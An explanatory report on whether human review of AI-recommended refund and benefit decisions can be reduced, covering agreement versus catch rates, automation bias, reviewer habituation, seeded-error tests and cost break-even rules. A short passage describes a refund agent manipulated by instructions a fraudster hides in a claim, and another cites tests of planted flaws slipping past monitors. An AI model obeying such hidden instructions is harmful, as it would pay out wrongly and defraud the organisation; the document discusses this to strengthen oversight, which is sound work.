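# Human review of automated refund and eligibility decisions: when it can be reduced or removed

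## How refund and eligibility decisions are made and reviewed

Companies and public bodies decide large numbers of claims, such as whether a shopper gets a refund for a faulty product or whether an applicant qualifies for a pension or food aid. Software has long done part of this work. Some organisations now use AI systems that read the claim, look up the records and propose an outcome, and many of them have a staff member check each proposal before it takes effect. These checks take time and money. Whether an organisation can reduce them depends on which errors they catch and what happens to people when a decision is wrong.

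### One claim from request to appeal

The running example is an invented online retailer. A customer buys a $60 lamp, it arrives cracked, and she asks for a refund.

When a customer requests a refund for a damaged lamp, the system turns her message into a record with an order number, a reason, an amount and a photograph. It then confirms that the account is hers, that the order exists, that the lamp cost $60 and that nobody has already refunded it. Next it retrieves the policy that applied on the date of purchase, which might require customers to report damage within 30 days and attach a picture. It compares the picture and the delivery record with her account. It uses these results to recommend approving, denying or referring the claim before any decision takes effect.

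The recommendation goes to a checkpoint, where a person must approve or change it. The payment system then sends $60, or the customer receives a refusal with reasons. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the retailer and then, in many countries, to a court or consumer tribunal.

An error in an early step affects the later ones. If the lookup returns the wrong order, the reviewer sees a well-argued recommendation about another customer's order.

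Jonathan's *Refund Decisions in Logic Apps* demonstrates a small automated refund system built with Microsoft's workflow software and an OpenAI language model. The system approves claims of up to $200 if the customer reports a damaged, defective or missing item. It pauses and emails a person if the amount is higher or the reason is unclear, and it denies claims that break the policy. In test runs, it approved a $145 claim for a damaged item automatically and held a $275.50 claim for a defective one for approval. The system relies on the amount and reason in the request, with no order lookup or photograph, so a retailer would have to add steps to verify the claim. It ends by emailing the customer and has no tool for paying the refund.

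### Recommending, deciding and paying

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people often treat as one. For the lamp, the prediction is an estimate that the claim is genuine. The recommendation is "approve". The decision is the retailer's commitment to pay, and execution is the transfer of $60. A system only makes a recommendation if a person must adopt its proposal before it takes effect. If the outcome takes effect without a person having reviewed that case, the system has made an automated decision.

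An approved refund can also go unpaid. The Indian Express' *Man denied boarding over name mismatch* (2026) describes an airline and a travel company that had both agreed to a refund but had not paid it. A consumer commission in Bengaluru ordered them to refund Rs 65,920 and pay Rs 13,000 in compensation and costs. Mishra (2026), in *Air India Failed To Refund ₹31,440 Despite Admitting Liability*, reports a similar ruling from Chandigarh. Neither case is evidence about AI, but both are a reason not to treat "approved" in a log as proof that the customer has been paid.

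The software behind the recommendation may follow fixed rules. For example, a rule might approve every damage claim filed within 30 days with a photograph. The same inputs always give the same result, and anyone can read the rule to see why. But a rule cannot interpret a paragraph about a lamp that worked for a day and then fell apart, so the customer has to fit her account into the fields of a form.

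A language-model agent can read a customer's written explanation of a claim. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes such an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as a language model with instructions, tools for acting on other systems and sometimes a memory. The agent plans its own steps. In one conversation, a refund agent might ask the customer for a second picture, search the order database and call the payment tool. This flexibility also creates risks, and IMDA lists wrong plans, tool calls with the wrong input and manipulation by outside text. A refund agent could then pay out on the wrong order or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the claim.

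Rules can limit what an agent does, but how reliably they do so depends on whether they are in the model's instructions or enforced outside the agent. Jonathan puts the $200 limit in the model's instructions, so it holds only as long as the model follows them. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a proposal from Amazon's cloud business for state benefit offices, puts the limits in a separate policy layer outside the agent. In its example, which covers the US food aid scheme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), one rule lets the agent approve a routine renewal if the household's income has not changed and the system's confidence score is at least 0.92. Another rule prevents the agent from approving a renewal if income has changed, whatever the agent's reasoning, and a prohibition overrides any permission.

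### The two errors

A wrong approval grants a claim that the rules, correctly applied, would refuse, and a wrong denial refuses a claim that they would grant. Suppose a customer requests a refund for a broken lamp under a policy that covers only damage in transit. If she dropped the lamp herself, a refund is a wrong approval. If the courier broke it but the system refuses her claim because it misread a dark photograph, the refusal is a wrong denial.

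Both definitions measure the outcome against the rules, because a reviewer can approve a wrong denial and a customer can accept one.

### When a person looks at the case

Organisations place human review at four points, and many use more than one.

| Kind of review | Cases a person sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the decision | Every case | The outcome, before it takes effect |
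| Exceptions only | Cases that rules or low confidence send to a person (the exception queue) | The outcome of those cases; the rest take effect unreviewed |
| Sampled checks afterwards | A selection of recorded automated decisions (the sampled log) | Later decisions; the organisation may also be able to repair the one it checked |
| Review on appeal | Cases that a claimant contests | The outcome, after the claimant has already met a refusal |

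Appeals give a lopsided picture, because a customer who received money she was not owed has no reason to complain.

IMDA's examples of human involvement include approval before any payment, approval only for payments above a set amount, and no approval but a possible audit afterwards. The refund for the $60 lamp would need a person's approval under the first arrangement, but would go through without it under the second if the limit were $200.

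AWS lays out a similar progression for benefits. The agent first drafts every determination for a caseworker to approve. It then approves routine cases alone, while unusual cases, denials and low-confidence cases go to staff. Finally, it gets full authority over selected types of case where it has shown sustained accuracy, and staff monitor the figures and handle escalations. At the middle stage, AWS would have a caseworker look at every denial first, whereas Jonathan lets his refund system send clear denials straight to the customer.

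Much of the literature describes these arrangements in terms of a loop. As Darapaneni and colleagues use the terms, a person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors a system that runs by default and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Usage varies, however, and the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" to mean the same thing.

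Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a firmer test, which is whether the decision could take effect without the person. A person whose sign-off is required is a "gate" and is in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine. Otherwise, the person is at most a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs without them. A reviewer with a veto window is a switch, because the decision goes ahead if nobody objects. Baum and Laux also count periodic log review as a delayed form of on-the-loop oversight, which can correct the system's future behaviour but not decisions already made.

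A company that describes its staff as "on the loop" may have someone watching claims live or someone reading last week's logs. Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" quite fits an exception queue, because staff are in the loop for the claims that reach them but don't see the rest. Either label is less informative than stating which cases a person sees and whether they see them before or after the decision takes effect.

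### How a benefit differs from a refund

A refund is based on a contract or consumer law. The sum is usually small, though airline ticket refunds can be large, and the transaction usually ends when the money arrives. A customer unfairly denied a $60 refund has a grievance and may shop elsewhere.

Benefit eligibility is a legal entitlement, and the payment may be most of a household's income. The applicant has no other provider. Because payments recur, a wrong denial can leave someone without money for rent or food month after month until somebody corrects it, and a wrong approval can build up a debt that the agency later tries to recover. The facts are also harder to establish than in a refund claim. A retailer needs to know what happened to one parcel, while a benefits office may need to know a household's income and composition, and must check them again at each renewal.

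AWS notes that American states face financial sanctions when error rates in SNAP determinations exceed 6%. Unlike retailers, public bodies may also have a legal duty to keep a person involved.

### What operators report

Air India's automated refund system is one of the better documented, though nearly all the documentation comes from the airline and its suppliers. Salesforce (2025), which supplies the software, announced the first rollout in April 2025. Refund requests had often passed back and forth between the contact centre, the refunds team and the customer, and the new system automated routine steps. The airline's technology chief claimed this only for "certain classes of refund cases".

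By September 2026, Salesforce was reporting that the system, which coordinates validations, approvals and back-office processing, had helped cut internal refund processing from about 14 days to about four hours. Bank processing time has not changed. The figures come from a Salesforce release carried in The Tribune's *Air India Accelerates Customer Service Transformation with Salesforce Agentforce*. Business Standard's *Air India expands Salesforce's AI use to streamline customer services* repeats them on Salesforce's authority and does not independently confirm them.

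Neither release gives the share of refunds that the system decides alone, the share that goes to staff, or the rate of wrong approvals and wrong denials. The September release mentions a 95% confidence threshold "with human oversight where required", but this applies to automated replies to customer emails, not refund decisions. Microsoft quotes the airline's technology chief as saying that its assistant handles 97% of more than four million customer queries, but this figure doesn't measure refund decisions either. A refund that takes four hours is better for the customer than one that takes two weeks only if the decision is right, and the published figures don't show how often it is.

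In February 2026, Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an English copy of Finnish plain-language news, reported that Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, had automated only about 20% of its decision-making. A new information system worth almost 600 million euros is meant to automate about 80% of decisions, starting with benefits such as the survivor's pension. According to the same report, Finnish law rules out full automation of discretionary benefits, such as social assistance.

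Kela nonetheless automates some denials of social assistance. Its list of automated decisions includes refusing a customer who has not submitted bank statements, provided nothing else in the case prevents automated processing. *Automated decision-making*, from the Finnish pension insurer Varma, describes legislation in force since 2023 that allows automation where a decision needs no case-specific consideration, or where a member of staff has already done that part. A refusal over a missing document presumably meets the first condition. It could still be wrong, for instance if the applicant sent the statements and somebody filed them under another case.

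A high rate of automation does not by itself mean that an agency relies on AI, because some automated steps, such as checking for a missing document, need no language model. Kela has separately set a goal of using AI as much as possible by 2035, including in benefit decisions.

### The retailer's starting figures

The invented retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a month, averaging $60 each and totaling $600,000. Its system recommends a decision on each claim, and a person reviews every recommendation before it takes effect. Coverage, the share of cases decided without human review, is therefore zero.

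Each review takes four minutes and costs $2. A month of reviews takes about 667 hours and costs $20,000, or roughly 3.3% of the sum claimed. Reviewers overrule 200 of the month's 10,000 recommendations (2%) and leave the other 9,800 unchanged, an agreement rate of 98%.

The review budget works out to $100 for each of the 200 recommendations the reviewer changed, on claims worth $60 on average. These figures alone don't justify dropping the check, because they don't show how many of the 200 changes were improvements, or how many of the other 9,800 recommendations were wrong when the reviewer approved them.

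## What human review adds, and why agreement does not show it

A manager looking for savings could easily read the retailer's 98% agreement rate as a reason to stop reviewing. The argument usually has four steps:

1. Reviewers accept 98% of the system's recommendations.
2. So the system is right about 98% of the time.
3. So review changes very little.
4. So the retailer can drop the review and save $20,000 a month.

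The retailer has measured the agreement rate and nothing else on this list.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The count of unchanged recommendations rises by one whether a reviewer studied the photograph of the cracked lamp and agreed with the system or clicked "accept" without opening the photograph. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on safety-critical work, likewise says that a record of a person's sign-off does not establish that what they accepted is correct.

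The agreement rate equals the system's accuracy if reviewers correct every error and never overturn a correct recommendation. It can also match by coincidence, if reviewers miss exactly as many errors as they introduce. The agreement rate does not show whether either condition holds. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object to agreement as a research measure and exclude studies that measured only agreement from their review. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and both can occur even when the agreement rate is 98%.

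Review changes only 200 of 10,000 decisions, or 2%, but its purpose is to correct errors, which may also be few. Those 200 changes could correct most of the system's errors or hardly any of them. In a benefits office, correcting 200 denials could allow 200 households to keep their income.

Whether a retailer can drop a review that changes few decisions depends partly on what an avoided error is worth, which the next section covers. Dropping it also assumes that reviewers change few decisions because the system is good. If they have instead stopped looking, the retailer will be left with a system that nobody checks and whose error rate nobody knows.

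### Three systems with the same agreement rate

Suppose three versions of the retailer each receive 10,000 claims, and reviewers overrule 200 recommendations in each. For simplicity, every claim ends in approval or denial, so overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome.

| | 300-error system | 1,000-error system | Error-free system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
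| Errors that reviewers correct | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Right recommendations that reviewers overturn | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Errors after review | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Net effect of review | 100 fewer errors | 200 fewer errors | 200 more errors |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% | Undefined |

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct. Reviewers of the 300-error system correct 150 errors, or 50%. Reviewers of the 1,000-error system correct more errors, 200, but only 20% of the total. The catch rate is undefined for the error-free system.

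The agreement rate can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the total number of overrulings. That total is the sum of errors corrected and right recommendations overturned, and 150 + 50, 200 + 0 and 0 + 200 all come to 200. The number of errors left after review is:

errors before review − errors corrected + right recommendations overturned

With 200 overrulings, review could therefore remove up to 200 errors or add up to 200. The errors that reviewers missed are not included in that total, because they are among the 9,800 recommendations the reviewers agreed with.

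Dropping review of the error-free system would save $20,000 a month and improve the decisions. Dropping it for the 1,000-error system would raise the number of errors from 800 to 1,000, although that system's 10% error rate is the more urgent problem. For the 300-error system, review costs $200 for each error it removes, net of the errors it introduces. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who bears the errors and how much they lose.

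The catch rate alone doesn't show what human review adds either. In the system that makes 300 errors, reviewers catch 150 of them but also overturn 50 correct recommendations, which cancels a third of the gain.

### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

A poor system can have a high agreement rate because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A reviewer might refuse the lamp claim because the system recommended denial, even though the crack is visible in the photograph. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, such as paying a claim that includes a recycled photograph the system did not flag.

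The same report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A refund screen that lets reviewers accept a decision with one click but requires a written explanation to overrule it would create the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

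*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists other causes that psychologists have identified, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, poor training and weak accountability. The supplier controls the software's interface, but the organisation using the software controls most of these other causes. A reviewer who has four minutes per claim and a growing queue may accept a wrong recommendation even if the screen is well designed.

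The size of the effect varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, on a task of identifying aircraft with an AI aid. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. A retailer therefore can't assume that a published figure describes its own staff.

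People also reject correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. Its estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about the same amount when it was wrong. But people who had already formed a view that conflicted with the AI's mostly kept it. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was correct, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was incorrect. This reluctance to switch protects against the system's errors, but it also leads people to overrule correct decisions, as in the error-free example.

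Reviewers may not notice that they are missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, so they felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. If the retailer's reviewers say they check carefully, that is therefore little evidence that they catch errors.

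### Habituation

Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first case. Habituation develops over time, as a long run of recommendations that seemed fine leads the reviewer to inspect the next one less closely.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this among people who review code written by AI agents. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposed changes to public software projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Yu and colleagues checked whether each person's later reviews differed from their earlier ones.

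Reviewers approved more often as they gained experience. When Yu and colleagues pooled the reviews and divided them into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. Splitting each reviewer's record into an early and a late half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The smaller figure is safer to use for a typical reviewer, because very active reviewers weigh heavily in the pooled groups. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

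Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code deserved more trust, they may have had too much work, or they may have stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues think the last explanation fits best with the decline in comments. But they had no measure of the code's quality over time, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the period. If the code improved, some of the rise was justified.

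The finding applies only partly to refunds. Code reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes they saw and could comment without giving a verdict, whereas the retailer's reviewers must settle every claim and already accept 98% of the automated decisions. A full-time refund reviewer spending four minutes on each claim would also see far more cases in a month than most of these code reviewers saw in seven months, so habituation would have more opportunity to develop. However, it would be hard to detect from the agreement rate, because halving the number of overrulings from 200 to 100 would raise agreement only from 98% to 99%.

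### Evidence that reviewers do catch errors

Most experiments on how people rely on AI recruit participants who are new to the task, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. There is some evidence that people with relevant training and access to the underlying records can do better.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied a task quite close to checking eligibility. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles debt cases, before one is granted, court staff must check that the plaintiff's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases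 with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and about a quarter faster. They corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. They accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but this reduced accuracy by less than the good recommendations raised it.

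The students worked under more favourable conditions than court staff. They had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, whereas court staff spend about four minutes and have no standard checklist. Serious defects were also rare in the test cases. Of the 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright, students with the assistant identified nine and those without it identified eight, so this comparison depends on a single case.

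The same paper reports on a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, handled under ordinary conditions. The court rejected none of them, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. No AI system made recommendations in those cases, but they still illustrate the flaw in the agreement argument, because anyone who took the court's 100% acceptance rate as a measure of the plaintiffs' accuracy would have missed all six defective requests.

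De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions by staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about which calls to investigate. A statistical tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled some high-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, and the researchers later worked out the score it should have shown.

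Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls displaying a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons. Staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the data that the fault had corrupted. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A refund reviewer who sees only the system's summary and has never decided a claim without the system has neither advantage. The study is also limited evidence about catch rates, because "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have displayed, which was itself only a prediction about the child.

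### Whether weak review is a reason to remove it

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often do no better when given an explanation of the algorithm's output.

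Green argues that such policies can therefore do harm. Promising that a person will check each decision reassures the public and helps agencies adopt flawed systems. It also shifts blame to front-line staff, who had no part in choosing or designing the system. He cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when critics objected, described it as a mere "second opinion" subject to human review.

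He also criticises guidance that reviewers should disagree regularly and that frequent agreement is a sign that decisions are effectively automated. The error-free system's reviewers might satisfy such guidance because they overrule 200 recommendations, but every one of those changes is a mistake.

Green mentions the Allegheny County findings but thinks most of the evidence points the other way. One reply is that the evidence mostly concerns review as organisations have arranged it, and that better arrangements exist. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend having reviewers form a judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, keeping workloads low enough that reviewers have time to think, and auditing a sample of agreements. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different ways of helping people check factual claims. Showing them the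 evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, was the only one that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. The retailer could similarly show reviewers the order, the photograph and the policy without the recommendation to deny.

Green would not simply remove the reviewers either. He wants agencies to give a written justification for using an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before starting. If the algorithm would need frequent correction, he wants the agency to improve it or abandon it.

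His critique is persuasive against counting a reviewer as a safeguard without evidence. It does not support the agreement argument, because a low catch rate is not evidence that the system works well. An organisation that discovers its reviewers catch 20% of errors needs better review or a better system, and it should know the system's own error rate before letting it decide alone.

Assumptions about reviewers can also affect the results of a whole programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food aid scheme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags. If they correct only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target when staff review only the flagged cases, and 24 reach it when staff also carry out ordinary reviews. An agency planning its budget on such a model would want to measure the correction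 rate among its own caseworkers.

### Measuring what reviewers contribute

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that organisations should have to demonstrate that human approval involves real review. Their draft framework sorts AI agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent belongs in the first of these tiers only if the approval log shows that people take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows that people accept proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would place the agent in the more autonomous tier, even if the software requires a click for every action.

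By this standard, the retailer might have human approval in name only. Approval times, edits and rejections are useful warning signs, but the retailer can't tell from them whether the decisions were right. To find out, it needs to test the reviewers' judgements against outcomes it has established independently.

**Overrule quality.** The retailer can begin with the 200 recommendations its reviewers changed, since it already knows which ones they are. Someone else decides each claim again without knowing what the system or the reviewer chose. In the three examples, this would show that 75%, 100% and none of the overrulings were correct. The retailer would see at once that review of the error-free system was harmful. But the reviewers of the 1,000-error system would look flawless, because the check covers only changed recommendations and so misses the 800 errors they let through.

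**Blind review.** To find those errors, the retailer has to check claims on which the system and the reviewer agreed. In a blind review, a person who has not seen the system's recommendation decides the claim from the original records. Suppose the retailer sends a random 500 of the 9,800 unchanged claims to blind review. If the blind reviewers are always right, they should find about eight errors for the 300-error system, about 41 for the 1,000-error system and none for the error-free one. The section on how many checked cases are enough explains the uncertainty in these estimates.

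Scaling up the errors found in the sample gives an estimate of how many the original reviewers missed, and the catch rate follows:

catch rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors missed)

Blind reviewers make mistakes too, so a disagreement shows only that somebody is wrong. To deal with this, Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants assess each requirement separately and took the majority view. The assistants spent about 14 minutes on a case, more than three times as long as the court's staff, so this method suits a sample of claims rather than every claim.

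The retailer could also ask its ordinary reviewers to enter a decision before they see the recommendation, then let them revise it. Comparing the two decisions would show what the recommendation changed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, describes an established measure of automation bias based on such records, the number of cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong output from the system. The same records show how often the system's output led a reviewer to correct a mistake.

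This method also improves the review itself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises an experiment in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred and trusted designs that did not require it.

Berger and colleagues examined a stricter arrangement in which the first reviewer never sees the AI's answer, and a second reviewer decides only if the two disagree. They estimated, by recombining decisions that people had already made, that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice. But it did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong, because second reviewers rejected the AI's incorrect answer only 47% of the time. It would also require a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation that mainly wants protection from the system's errors might reasonably choose differently from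 one that wants the most correct decisions overall.

**Seeded errors.** The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them recommendations known to be wrong. A retailer could take 100 old claims with settled outcomes, reverse the correct recommendations and mix the claims into the normal flow of work. If reviewers correct 50, their catch rate on the seeded errors is 50%. Hsu and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which the organisation intercepts each planted action before it takes effect. Interception is especially important for benefits, where a test denial that reached an applicant could stop a real payment.

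Seeding works even if the system makes almost no errors of its own. Together with the check on overrulings, it also gives an estimate of how many errors the system makes. If reviewers correct half of the seeded errors and 150 real ones, the cases they reviewed probably contained about 300 real errors. If they correct only a fifth of the seeded errors but 200 real ones, the total is probably about 1,000.

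The estimate depends on the seeded errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of AI tools on them. The seven errors that no tool found were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He notes that nobody knows how closely his mix of errors resembles the errors in real papers. If the retailer seeds only obvious mismatches, such as a photograph of the wrong product, it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch and underestimate how many the system makes. It should include claims with something missing, such as a courier's damage report that the system failed to retrieve.

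A seeding test should also record false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If refund reviewers overruled recommendations at those rates, then for the system that makes 300 errors they would correct 132 of them and overturn 970 of the 9,700 correct recommendations. The experts also often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings, so the retailer should count a planted error as caught only if the reviewer changes the outcome.

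If the retailer uses automated checks alongside human reviewers, it may want to test them together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns the oversight of AI agents inside AI companies, proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For the retailer, this would be the share of planted errors that both its fraud filter and its staff miss.

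**Review time.** Time stamps are easy to collect, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention. The retailer's four-minute average could include many approvals that took five seconds, too short a time to open the photograph and read the policy. The recorded time needs to cover only active work on the claim. In the code-review study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from a change being ready to a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer in a queue, while the number of comments fell.

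## The cost of a wrong approval and of a wrong denial

The retailer can use blind review and seeded errors to measure how many errors its reviewers remove. It can't tell from that number whether removing them is worth $20,000 a month, because a lost $15 and a lost month's rent each count as one error.

### The break-even rule

Let p0 be the share of decisions that are wrong without review and pR the share that are wrong with it. L is the average loss from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, errors cost an average of p0 × L per case. With review, they cost pR × L, and the organisation also pays c. On cost alone, review is therefore worth keeping when:

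c < (p0 − pR) × L

For the retailer, the cost of reviewing a case, c, is $2. In the 300-error system from the previous section, review lowers the error rate from 3% to 2%. Review is therefore worth its cost only if 0.01 × L is more than $2, so L, the loss from a wrong decision, must exceed $200. In the 1,000-error system, review lowers the error rate by two percentage points, so L need only exceed $100.

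A threshold of $200 is high when the average claim is $60. If every error that review removed were a wrong approval costing $60, the retailer would spend $20,000 a month to save $6,000. Review of ordinary refunds can pay for itself only if some errors cost far more than the refund.

### Who loses from each error

Review can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so the rule needs a separate term for each:

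c < (a0 − aR) × LA + (d0 − dR) × LD

Here a is the share of cases that end in a wrong approval, d is the share that end in a wrong denial, and LA and LD are the average losses from a wrong approval and a wrong denial, respectively.

Suppose a wrong approval costs $60 and a wrong denial costs $260, counting the refund, the customer's time and the lost profit on orders she would otherwise have placed. Suppose also that reviewing the 300-error system removes a net 100 errors from 10,000 cases. If the reviewers mainly look for fraud, they might remove 130 wrong approvals a month but add 30 wrong denials. The first change saves $7,800 and the second costs $7,800, so the retailer spends $20,000 on review for no benefit. If they mainly look for unfair refusals, they might remove 130 wrong denials and add 30 wrong approvals, which saves $32,000 before the cost of review.

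Which decisions need human review also depends on whose losses count. A retailer that wrongly refuses a $60 refund keeps the $60. If one in five of those customers stops shopping there, and each would have brought in $150 of profit, the retailer loses an average of $30 per wrong denial and is still $30 better off. A retailer that counted only its own money would stop reviewing denials before it stopped reviewing approvals. A benefits agency has a similar incentive, since a wrong denial lowers its spending until someone appeals.

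An organisation can also shift the work of checking to the people it makes decisions about. Under Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme described below, the government saved staff time by making recipients explain differences between two sets of income records. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate inquiry's report, describes this checking as largely outsourced to recipients. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, reports that some recipients had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If a retailer drops a $2 review and each customer then spends half an hour proving her claim, the customer's time is probably worth more than the $2 saved.

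### How the two errors differ

A wrong approval usually costs no more than the amount paid. A wrong denial can cost more than the amount refused, because a family that misses a month's benefit may also face late fees or lose its home.

Either error can be hard to reverse. To undo a wrong approval, the retailer has to ask a customer to return money, and $60 is rarely worth pursuing. A wrong denial is easier to correct in principle, but paying the money later does not undo an eviction. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved a court settlement for Robodebt's victims more than six years after the scheme ended. The last individually assessed payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

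Complaints, like appeals, rarely reveal wrong approvals. They also miss wrong denials, because a wrongly refused customer may give up or never learn that she had grounds to complain. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) noted that many people who receive social security are vulnerable and ill-equipped to challenge a debt.

Complaint totals are also hard to interpret. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* reports that complaints about AI and automation to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer body, rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025. Companies may have made more mistakes or automated more of their service. Many of the customers were frustrated that they could not reach a person, which is a different problem from a wrong decision.

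An automated system can make as many errors on average as human reviewers but concentrate them in a few months. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 claims a month and make independent mistakes in 1% of them. They would make about 100 errors a month, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Suppose an automated system handling the same claims usually makes no errors, but each month has a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every decision wrong. It would also average 100 errors a month, but would make all 10,000 decisions wrongly in a bad month. The system would have an 89% chance of completing its first year without an error, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe.

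A faulty rule usually affects one type of claim. For example, if a rule requires a photograph of the damage, the system will keep denying every claim for a parcel that never arrived. Some human reviewers would notice the problem and make an exception. But once the retailer knows about the fault, it can find all the claims the rule affected and correct them together. It can't do this with scattered human mistakes, although reviewers who all follow the same bad instruction will also repeat an error.

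### Three decisions

In the invented figures below, staff time costs $30 an hour, the same rate as the retailer's $2 for four minutes. The last column is the cost of review divided by the loss.

| Decision | Cost of review | Loss from a wrong denial | Reduction in wrong denials needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a $15 box of fruit | $2 | $25 | 8 percentage points |
| Refusal of a $900 phone refund for suspected fraud | $20 | $1,000 | 2 percentage points |
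| Stopping a family's benefit of $1,200 a month | $60 | $6,000 | 1 percentage point |

Reviewing the fruit claims would have to prevent eight wrong denials in every 100 claims to cover its cost, or more than 13 wrong approvals if those cost $15 each. The fruit will also be thrown away within days, so a later check could show little. The retailer would do better to approve these claims automatically and limit how often one customer can make them.

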